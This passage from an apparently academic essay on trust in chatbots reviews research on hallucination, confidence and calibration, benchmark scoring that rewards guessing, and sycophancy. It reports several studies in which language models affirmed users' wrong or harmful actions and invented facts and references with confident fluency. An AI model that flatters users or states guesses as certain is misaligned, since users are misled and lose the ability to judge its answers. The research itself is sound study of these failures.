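It is unclear whether a hallucination on one topic lowers trust on others. Participants in the survey described trusting models more on some matters than on others, and one would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge. But that is a general policy, and doesn't show how a particular error changes trust on other topics. Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination suggests that the loss of trust should depend on how rarely a fact is mentioned more than on its topic. On their account, an invented birthday is a reason to doubt the model on other rarely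 mentioned facts, whatever their subject, and only a weak reason to doubt it on well-known facts about the same person.

### A slip, a lack of ability or a lie

On this evidence, people seldom treat a hallucination as a lie. Many treat it as a slip, particularly if they already knew that language models make mistakes or if the model corrects itself. A substantial minority lose a lot of trust, which suggests that they see the error as a sign that the model lacks ability.

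Based on Dietvorst and colleagues' results, we would have expected more people to react this way. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose between a model and another forecaster, with money at stake, whereas a chatbot user can trust the chatbot less and keep using it. A statistical model also can't explain or correct its mistake in conversation. This explanation is tentative because no single experiment has varied all of these factors.

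A hallucination could look like a lie if the chatbot stood by it. The accountant who falsely denied an honest mistake lost her reputation for integrity, and *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments in which a robot's denial was sometimes worse than no response. A user who already expects a chatbot to serve itself or its maker may suspect a lie sooner.

An apology can help restore trust after an error, even though it is doubtful whether a chatbot can apologise. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) raises the objection that a real apology requires beliefs and intentions, but also reports that people generally like robots more, and are more likely to use them again, if they apologise. When an accountant promises to study the tax code after a mistake, her client has some reason to expect better work. A chatbot's apology does not retrain the model, so the user has no comparable reason to expect fewer hallucinations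 in the next conversation.

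## Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People often have to judge a source's competence before they have caught it in a mistake. One rule of thumb they use, the *confidence heuristic*, is that whoever sounds more confident probably knows more.

### Why the rule can be a good one

J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen's 1995 theory assumes that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive than tentative ones, as Pulford, Colman and colleagues explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018). Thomas and McFadyen proved that these two habits lead people to the best joint decision when they want the same outcome but have different information. Neither partner gains by bluffing, because a bad choice hurts them both.

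Suppose two friends have to agree on one of two paths across a marsh, and only one path is dry. One friend picks the dry path 90% of the time and the other is guessing, but neither knows how good the other's information is. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, they will take the dry path 70% of the time. If they say honestly how sure they are and follow the surer one, they will take it 90% of the time. If both always sound certain, they can't use confidence to tell who is better informed, and they are back to 70%.

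Pulford and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of students. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to identify a culprit among nine photographs. One member of each pair had a good computer-made likeness of the culprit and the other had a poor one. Neither could see their partner's likeness. They earned most if both chose the culprit, half as much if they agreed on someone innocent, and nothing if they disagreed. The partner with the good likeness prevailed on 61% of trials and the other on 32%. In a pilot study without partners, people with a poor likeness had chosen the culprit only 7% of the time.

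The researchers suspected that the students had spent too much time comparing ears and eyebrows. In two further experiments, pairs judged the sizes of simple shapes, which gave them less to argue about, and the better-informed partner prevailed on 86% and 85% of trials. Whether they talked face to face or typed messages made no significant difference, so listeners evidently don't need to see or hear a speaker to recognise confidence. Who suggested an answer first seems to have been an important cue. The better-informed partner answered first on 73% of trials in the last experiment, and students who often answered first also tended to prevail when their evidence was weak.

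Confidence is a less reliable sign of knowledge when interests conflict. In the experiment in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, a player could win twice as much by being the only one to choose the right shape. Better-informed players opened with the right answer on 63% of trials, held it back on 31% and opened with a lie on 6%. Some of their partners were wary, and about a fifth of the honest opening answers did not convince the partner.

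Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer, whose confidence is unlikely to persuade a customer who knows the dealer wants a sale. A source with no visible motive gives listeners no such reason to ignore its confidence. They may therefore treat it as a partner who shares their goals, and take its confidence as a sign of knowledge.

### Measuring whether confidence is justified

Calibration is the match between how confident a source sounds and how often it is right. In the invented example below, three advisers answer the same 100 questions about medicines, and each gets 76 right.

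| Adviser | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 95% | 40 | 38 (95%) | None |
| **Anna** | 70% | 40 | 28 (70%) | None |
| **Anna** | 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | None |
| **Boris** | 95% | 100 | 76 (76%) | 19 points |
| **Clara** | 76% | 100 | 76 (76%) | None |

Anna and Clara are both perfectly calibrated, but only Anna's confidence helps a listener tell right answers from wrong ones. This property, called *discrimination*, can be measured as the probability that a person was more confident of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Anna scores 75%, while Boris and Clara score 50%, which is no better than chance.

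Suppose the woman with high blood pressure needs answers to all 100 questions. As before, acting on a wrong answer is ten times as bad as phoning a pharmacist, so she should phone whenever the chance of error is above 10%. With Anna, she phones about the 60 less confident answers and accepts the other 40, two of which are wrong, so the total burden equals that of 80 calls. With Clara, she phones about all 100. With Boris, she never phones, and his 24 errors are as bad as 240 calls, although he knows as much as the other two.

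### When a confident source turns out to be wrong

People sometimes prefer an overconfident adviser to a well-calibrated one. Price and Stone, in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), asked students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more and, in the experiment that tested it, had made more correct predictions.

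But a confident source can end up less credible than an unsure one when listeners discover an error. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. The witness was either certain or unsure, and half the students read a version in which the witness made a mistake. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one if the witness made no mistake, but less credible if the witness made one. In a second study, 103 participants compared two witnesses to a car accident. They found the certain one more credible at first, but the unsure one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day.

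MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they have evidence about a particular speaker's calibration. Young children seem not to use that evidence. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that five- and six-year-olds judged informants by their confidence and accuracy, but only adults judged them less favorably for poor calibration.

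The two sets of findings seem to conflict. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suggest in *Cheap talk and credibility* that they differ because of how easily people can check whether a source is right. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs with advice from a fictional adviser, who claimed to be about 95% or about 30% confident and was either right or wrong about the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time and later rated the adviser's credibility.

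| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **About 95% confident** | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| **About 30% confident** | 3.67 | 2.84 |

The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. Without feedback, those with a confident adviser moved 93% of the way towards the advice on average, compared with 60% for those with an unsure one. The accuracy of the advice made no difference, because they had no way of knowing it. Other participants could give up lottery tickets to get feedback. A confident adviser made them less likely to do so, with only 35% ever getting feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser.

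Even when feedback was free, it affected advisers' reputations more clearly than their influence. Participants rated the confident adviser who was repeatedly wrong as the least credible, but that adviser's advice did not move their estimates significantly less than equally wrong advice from an unsure adviser.

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) explain the penalty in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* by arguing that confident speakers stake more of their reputation on a message, and that listeners have reason to believe them because they will suffer if it is wrong. In their experiments, a confident adviser and an unsure one gave the same advice. People tended to follow the confident one, but trusted the unsure one more after the advice failed. A confident adviser also lost more trust than one people had followed for their competence. The advice was bad in both cases, so the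 difference fits the idea that listeners were punishing a broken commitment.

Speakers can avoid the penalty by showing their confidence without stating it. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people who had stated their confidence outright lost standing once their poor performance came to light. Those who had shown confidence only through their manner still made a better impression than cautious people, unless their manner clearly referred to a claim that others could check. A loud voice doesn't commit a speaker to being 95% sure of anything in particular, so the speaker can deny having been overconfident.

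### Whether language models have access to their own uncertainty

Confidence is a dependable sign of knowledge when speakers can tell how uncertain they are, have a reason to be truthful about it, and face consequences if listeners catch them overstating their confidence. Language models can tell how uncertain they are fairly well, at least in the sense that the probabilities they compute are related to how often they are right.

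Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave each of the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 both matched Anna's discrimination score of 75% on the multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o scored 78% on the trivia. Newer models have replaced all three. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on these kinds of questions.

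This counts against the claim by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc that nothing inside a language model distinguishes true sentences from false ones. A model that could only guess which of its answers were right would score 50%.

Kalai and colleagues explain why calibration tends to emerge in pretraining. Training penalises a model more when it gave less probability to the text that came next. If a model gives too much probability overall to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct this. Later training can undo some of this calibration. Charts that OpenAI published in 2023 show GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

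A model's internal calibration doesn't help a user who sees only its words. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident of each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. If every reply states "The answer is X", the model is perfectly calibrated, but its users receive 15 false statements that look just like the true ones.

### Why training and scoring reward guessing

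Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three would realise that the model was guessing, but a user who asks once sees only one exact date.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute such answers partly to benchmarks that reward a lucky guess but not an admission of ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank that answer below a fair one that contains a hallucination.

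The argument about scoring proves what a model should do to get a high score, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers chasing high scores. Human raters may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the scoring models built from their ratings give such answers higher scores. DeVilling likewise argues that preference training rewards models for sounding sure. But Kalai and colleagues point out that training on human feedback has also reduced some errors, such as repeating conspiracy theories, so it doesn't only make models bluff.

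Their proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and tell the model how large the penalty is. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering would be

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

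which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, 75% means three points, and 90% means nine. The woman asking about the painkiller would want the 90% threshold, since she should phone the pharmacist whenever the chance of error is above 10%. Some human exams have used the same idea, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these thresholds to the benchmarks that already dominate the rankings. They argue that a separate hallucination test would help less because the main benchmarks would still reward guesses.

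Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and output "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would have limited use, but it shows that gaps in knowledge needn't lead to confident falsehoods.

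### What a confident mistake costs a chatbot

Vullioud and colleagues argue that confidence is worth believing partly because the speaker has something to lose. A chatbot has no reputation of its own to protect, but its developer does. The survey in which 31% of users reported a significant loss of trust after hallucinations suggests that mistakes can harm the developer. But they do so only if users notice them, and Sah and colleagues' results suggest that users will check confident answers less often.

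In an example DeVilling gives from 2024, a user asked a chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it replied that it was 3:47 p.m. When the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time, the chatbot apologised and agreed. A person who invented the time would risk embarrassment and might be more careful with the next question. The chatbot's retraction did not by itself make its next answer more cautious. A penalty for wrong answers during training could have some of the effect that embarrassment has on people.

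Chatbots may also benefit from the deniability that Tenney, Meikle and colleagues found when people express confidence through their manner. Fluent, well-organised prose suggests that the writer knows the subject, but it doesn't state a level of confidence that a user could later hold against the chatbot. This comparison is speculative because those experiments involved only people. Being the first to suggest an answer was the most persuasive cue in Pulford and colleagues' experiments, but it is similarly uninformative with chatbots. A chatbot usually answers first, whatever it knows, because the user has asked it a question.

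### What users conclude from a chatbot's answers

Kubsch argues that a model's fluent, confident prose looks trustworthy whether or not it is, and cites an audit of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, in which 44.5% of the references were fabricated. An invented reference has an author, a title and a year, just like a real one.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In their first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The participants' discrimination scores averaged 59% to 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

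The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Participants who were used to chatbots doing better might reasonably have expected more, so the study may exaggerate how much users overestimate chatbots in ordinary use. But those expectations wouldn't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong. Most of them lacked expert knowledge of the subjects and had little except the model's explanation to judge by.

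Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of explanations from a bare statement of the answer to a median of about 60 to 115 words, depending on the model. People trusted short explanations more than bare statements, and long ones most. But their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. Detail from a person may be a sign of knowledge, since it takes effort to invent, but a language model can produce a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

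### Whether hedging improves judgement or only lowers trust

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" could make users more sceptical of every answer, or help them recognise which answers to doubt. Kubsch draws the same distinction with two terms from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity* is how well a reader tells sound answers from unsound ones, and the *criterion* is how sound an answer must seem before the reader trusts it.

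In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the researchers instructed the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal confidence. Participants trusted answers less when the wording was less confident. The researchers then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people in the first experiment had. Because the researchers selected these cases afterwards, no participant used a chatbot that consistently hedged in the right places. Someone who did might learn to rely on the hedges more.

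Even accurate hedges did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who has no better one, but more useful to someone who can look the matter up or, like the woman with the painkiller, phone a pharmacist.

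Other ways of showing users a system's confidence have had mixed results. Kubsch cites research in which confidence displays and explanations sometimes reduced overreliance, but sometimes made people accept more answers, right or wrong.

Hedging can make an adviser look more knowledgeable. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. It also reports that advisers could appear more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. If the same is true of chatbots, one that hedged at random could gain credibility without helping users spot its mistakes.

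## Flattery and agreement from a source with nothing to gain

A source can also gain trust by being agreeable. Psychologists use the word *ingratiation* for anything people do to be liked, such as paying compliments, agreeing or doing favours. Only the motive distinguishes it from ordinary kindness. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam because you want to borrow the friend's car later.

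### Why flattery is hardest for people who need something

The psychologist Edward Jones, who published the classic account of ingratiation in 1964, noted that people usually ingratiate themselves because they want something, such as a date, a loan or a good grade. An employee who needs a raise has more reason to praise the boss than a passing visitor does, but the employee's praise is easier to doubt because anyone can see that the employee depends on the boss.

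Skilled flatterers try to hide their motive. According to JoVE, which publishes educational science videos, they agree on important matters and disagree on minor ones, and they praise qualities that people hope they have but aren't sure of. *How expert schmoozers trick themselves into liking their target* (Fradera, 2016) describes another method, used by company directors. If they can talk themselves into liking a powerful person before flattering them, there is less insincerity to detect.

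*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum post that summarises the 69 studies Gordon combined, gives the average effect (*d*) as 0.31 for flattery, 0.23 for agreeing with someone's opinions and 0.05 for doing favours.

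Ingratiation worked less well when its targets could see through it, but it still helped somewhat. Transparency may also explain why ingratiation did worse outside the laboratory, where its average effect was negative. The difference between laboratory and field studies was no longer significant once Gordon accounted for transparency. Perhaps colleagues can more easily notice when one of them is putting on an act.

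An employee's compliments can seem suspicious to a boss who decides the employee's raise. A chatbot doesn't visibly depend on its user in this way, even if its maker benefits when the user comes back. If visible need makes flattery less effective, a chatbot's flattery should work unusually well.

### Why people believe praise that onlookers doubt

Onlookers suspect flattery more readily than the people who receive it do. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reviews several reasons, drawing partly on Vonk (2002). Praise is pleasant, it makes people feel that they owe something in return, and it fits the good opinion that most people already have of themselves. Onlookers get none of the pleasure, so they are more inclined to look for a selfish motive.

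Explaining away may account for part of this difference. If someone believes she writes well, the obvious explanation for a compliment on her writing is that it is true. An onlooker with no opinion of her writing has more reason to suspect that the speaker wants something.

Rogers and colleagues ran seven main and six supplementary studies, with 4,612 participants in all. Participants who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer often thought the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and they considered such leaders less competent. But someone talking to a chatbot alone has no onlooker to point out the flattery.

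Recognising flattery doesn't remove its effect. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a leaflet in which a department store praised their sense of fashion. According to their university (HKUST, 2010), participants who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store as more sincere than those who could take their time. In a second experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that had not flattered them. When they chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% when they chose three days later.

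Chan and Sengupta conclude that people react favourably to flattery at first, and that this reaction persists even after they think about the motive and correct their opinion. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, the quick reactions predicted people's stated plans to shop at the store that had flattered them better than their considered opinions did. Flattery had more effect on people who had just written about something they wanted to change in themselves than on people who had written about a trait they valued.

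The store obviously wanted to sell clothes, and its flattery still had some effect. Discounting flattery therefore seems to protect people only partly, even when they have a reason to do it.

### Praise from machines

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether people respond to flattery from a computer. The 41 participants worked with a computer on a task and received one of three kinds of feedback: sincere praise, praise they knew had nothing to do with their performance, or plain feedback. Compared with the plain-feedback group, those who received the meaningless praise felt better, thought they had done better and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded similarly to people who received sincere praise.

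*Flattery* (2008), a philosophical article, defines flatterers as people who praise others excessively to win their favour. A computer that compliments people regardless of their performance wants nothing from them, so by this definition it doesn't flatter. Participants in an experiment who were praised by such a computer reacted much as people do to human flatterers, although the only motive they could have suspected was the experimenters'.

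The experiment was too small to show that sincere and meaningless praise work equally well. With about 14 people in each group, it would have missed a real difference of half a standard deviation roughly three times in four. *Sincere praise and flattery* did find a difference when an animated face praised participants. Sincere praise made them happiest, but flattery still pleased them more than the control condition did. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* cites a later study in which only people with a lot of computer experience reacted to a computer's flattery as people do to flattery from humans, although one might expect experience to make people more sceptical.

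*Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) gives more direct evidence about motives, from five studies of compliments by shop staff and service robots. Customers responded better to flattery when it came from a robot, but they preferred genuine praise from a human. They thought humans flattered them out of selfishness and praised them out of kindness, whereas a robot seemed to have no motive at all. A source with no apparent motive therefore escapes the suspicion that flattery arouses, but it also gets no credit for kindness. Making the robot look more human didn't change what people thought about its motives. Drawing attention to its thought processes did, and this strengthened their preference for praise over flattery.

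### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots can please users without complimenting them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *social sycophancy* for affirming a user's actions, outlook or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it validates the user while contradicting what they said.

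Cheng and colleagues first used three sets of messages to measure how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed these actions 49% more often than people did.

| What users described | Messages | How often models affirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| **General requests for advice** | 3,027 | 48% more than people, who affirmed 39% |
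| **Conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong** | 2,000 | 51% |
| **Harmful, deceptive or illegal actions** | 6,560 | 47% |

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives an example from the second set, in which someone asked whether it was wrong to have left rubbish in a park with no bins.

The 48% appears to be a difference in percentage points, which would mean that the models affirmed about 87% of the actions on which they took a side. The human rate for the Reddit conflicts was zero because the researchers selected posts in which the community had judged against the writer. The rates also leave out answers that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action. For the harmful actions, the typical model gave only about 1,400 answers that took a side, so it seems to have explicitly affirmed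 about a tenth of the whole set. That is still a lot of support for actions such as forging signatures and lying to employers. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict that a Reddit community had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed average ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the version that disapproved of the participant's actions.

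| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or neutral style** | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| **Imagined conflict, with replies attributed to a human or an AI** | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| **Own conflict, live conversation** | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things, which may partly explain the results, though this analysis was exploratory.

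Participants nevertheless thought better of the chatbot that took their side. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They also rated it 6% to 8% higher for competence and 6% to 9% higher for integrity. Taking their side therefore made the chatbot seem both more knowledgeable and better intentioned.

Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". It had instructions to side with the participant, but it had no connection with either party to the quarrel, so people who judge neutrality by whether a source has a stake would naturally mistake it for an impartial judge. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, sycophantic replies had more influence on participants who considered the adviser objective. Participants trusted replies more when they thought a human had written them,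 but the supposed author made no significant difference to how much the replies influenced them.

The experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the approval. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the right. Some participants who became more certain may have been correct, and some who heard disapproval may have apologised without needing to. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, because a large group of outsiders had already judged them. The effects there were also larger.

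### When agreement looks fake

People sometimes notice a chatbot's flattery. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it "overly flattering or agreeable". In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested what makes agreement seem insincere. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It began with a balanced overview, asked for the participant's opinion, and then either argued for that opinion or kept presenting both sides. It also either praised the participant or stayed neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

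| | Argued for the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| **Praised the user** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Stayed neutral in tone** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it came with praise, but more authentic when it came in a neutral tone. Authenticity ratings predicted how much participants trusted the chatbot. Sun and Wang suggest that people don't question one friendly signal, but that two together make them wonder whether the chatbot is trying to persuade them. This resembles the employee's problem, except that participants became suspicious of the chatbot's manner, not of anything it needed.

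The evidence is modest, because the interaction was only just significant (p = 0.033) and participants hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81. But one result from Cheng and colleagues is consistent with it. In their first experiment, taking the participant's side raised ratings of the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm and humanlike than when it was neutral. Warmth did not significantly affect how much the reply changed participants' view of the conflict. Removing the compliments would therefore make a chatbot's sycophancy harder to notice, and might not make the chatbot any less misleading.

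### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths argue in *A rational analysis of the effects of sycophantic AI* (2026) that sycophancy would mislead even someone who had no vanity and reasoned perfectly from the evidence. This happens when a chatbot selects examples to fit the user's hypothesis and the user treats them as a fair sample of the world.

In a hypothetical example, a manager thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague is working against her. If he is, 70% of his emails will sound hostile, and if he isn't, 30% will. In fact he isn't. She tells a chatbot about her suspicion and asks it to show her ten of his emails. Each hostile email should multiply her odds that he is working against her by 7/3, and each friendly one should multiply them by 3/7.

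A chatbot that picks emails at random will typically show her three hostile ones and seven friendly ones. Her odds fall from 1.5 to about 0.05, so she gives her suspicion a 5% chance of being true. A sycophantic chatbot picks the mixture she would expect if she were right, which is seven hostile emails and three friendly ones. Her odds rise to about 44, and she becomes 98% confident of something false, even though every email is genuine and her arithmetic is correct.

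The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If *h* is the user's hypothesis and the chatbot draws each piece of evidence *d* from the distribution that *h* predicts, the average change in the logarithm of her odds is

Σ P(*d* | *h*) × log [P(*d* | *h*) / P(*d* | not *h*)]

This sum is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the two hypotheses predict different evidence. It doesn't depend on which hypothesis is true, so she will tend to grow more confident whether she is right or wrong, without learning which she is. Batista and Griffiths found a similar pattern when people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Participants were much more likely to find the rule when they saw examples drawn at random from it than when they worked with an ordinary chatbot.

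A campaigner who mentions only the findings in favour of a new bus scheme misleads people in a similar way, but always in the same direction. Two residents who compared what he had told them would find that it was the same, and could work out which side he was on. A sycophantic chatbot has no side of its own, so if the colleague asked it whether the manager was working against him, it would select evidence for that as well.

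The manager could avoid being misled if she knew how the chatbot chose the emails. If it always picks ones that match her suspicion, the ten emails are worthless as evidence and she should stay at 60%. If she thinks there is an even chance that it does this, she should end up 74% confident instead of 98%. So even a half-believed warning about sycophancy would make a large difference to a perfect reasoner.

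### Warnings about sycophancy

Real users respond much less than that. Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested warnings on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each participant discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, which said one of three things:

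- the chatbot was an AI and not a human
- it was an AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same, with a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being

The first banner had no detectable effect on anything. The table shows the effects of the other two, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
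|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the chatbot's integrity** | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| **Trust in its competence** | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| **How objective it seemed** | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| **Likelihood of using it again** | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| **Belief in having been in the right** | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

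Warnings about a sycophantic chatbot lowered its perceived objectivity by 0.11 and participants' belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of the chatbot without making them less susceptible to it. But the two effects were almost the same size, so the contrast is less sharp than this conclusion suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to look for effects of at least 0.15, and their confidence intervals for the belief in being right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so the warnings could still have a small but useful benefit.

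The study does show that the warnings left most of the influence in place. Going by the confidence interval Cheng and colleagues report, sycophancy in the live conversations raised people's belief that they were in the right by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The best estimate is that the warnings removed about a seventh of this effect, and they are unlikely to have removed more than about a third. By comparison, telling people about a political chatbot's aim and instructions halved its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

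### Why revealing an aim to persuade works better

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure was more definite than Ibrahim and colleagues'. It told participants what their chatbot had instructions to do, whereas the other told participants what their chatbot "may" do if they were wrong. Most people in a quarrel don't think they are wrong. Someone who believes she was right will see the chatbot's agreement as correct, so she can accept the warning and still find nothing in the conversation that it applies to. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related point that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

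Participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also had fewer counterarguments to draw on. The political chatbot argued for a position that many of its users didn't hold, and those who knew its aim looked for flaws and thought of counterarguments. All the messages in Wood and Quinn's forewarning studies likewise opposed what people already thought. A sycophantic chatbot argues for the user's own position, so the arguments that come to her mind most easily support what the chatbot says, and to resist it she would have to argue the other person's case against herself.

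Another possibility is that the warnings changed people's opinions of the chatbot but not their feelings about the conversation. Neither warning made participants feel less understood, validated or cared for, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings. This would fit Chan and Sengupta's finding that people still react favourably to flattery after they have discounted it. A warning might even backfire if it makes people think they understand how the chatbot works, since other research has found that this belief can make them rely on its advice more.

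Motive could also explain the difference. A chatbot instructed to change people's minds and hide that it is doing so sounds like a manipulator, so people have a reason to doubt that it means well, whereas one that agrees too easily sounds like a well-meaning friend with a weakness. If people guard mainly against sources that want something from them, the description of the agreeable chatbot should alarm them less, although the manager's example shows that such a chatbot can mislead them just as badly.

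No one has tested these explanations directly, and some of the gap may come from differences in the experiments' design. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a banner and a detailed card, while Ibrahim and colleagues used only a short banner. One experiment measured opinions about public policy, and the other measured how people judged their own conduct, which they may be more reluctant to revise. This difference in subject probably isn't the whole explanation, because Ibrahim and colleagues also cite work in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots produce in political discussions.

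An experiment could separate some of these possibilities by telling users that Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as justified whatever they had done. If this worked as well as revealing an aim to persuade, the problem with the warnings was probably their vagueness. If it didn't, people may find it hard to discount a message they agree with, even when they know they would have received it regardless.

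## Whether a language model can testify

Under Sperber and colleagues' definition, a source passes the benevolence check only if it intends to tell this audience the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model intends anything. If it doesn't, every model fails the check on every question, including the ones it answers correctly, so the check can't help anyone decide which answers to believe.

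Much of the disagreement concerns testimony, which means telling someone something in a way that gives them a reason to believe it on the teller's word. Suppose the woman with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can safely add the painkiller to her tablets. It correctly answers that she can't, and she believes it. Her belief is true, but theories differ on whether it counts as knowledge and whether it came from testimony. Philosophers are unlikely to agree soon. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about what models can do to much older disagreements about the nature of language and thought.

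### Whether she needs grounds for trust

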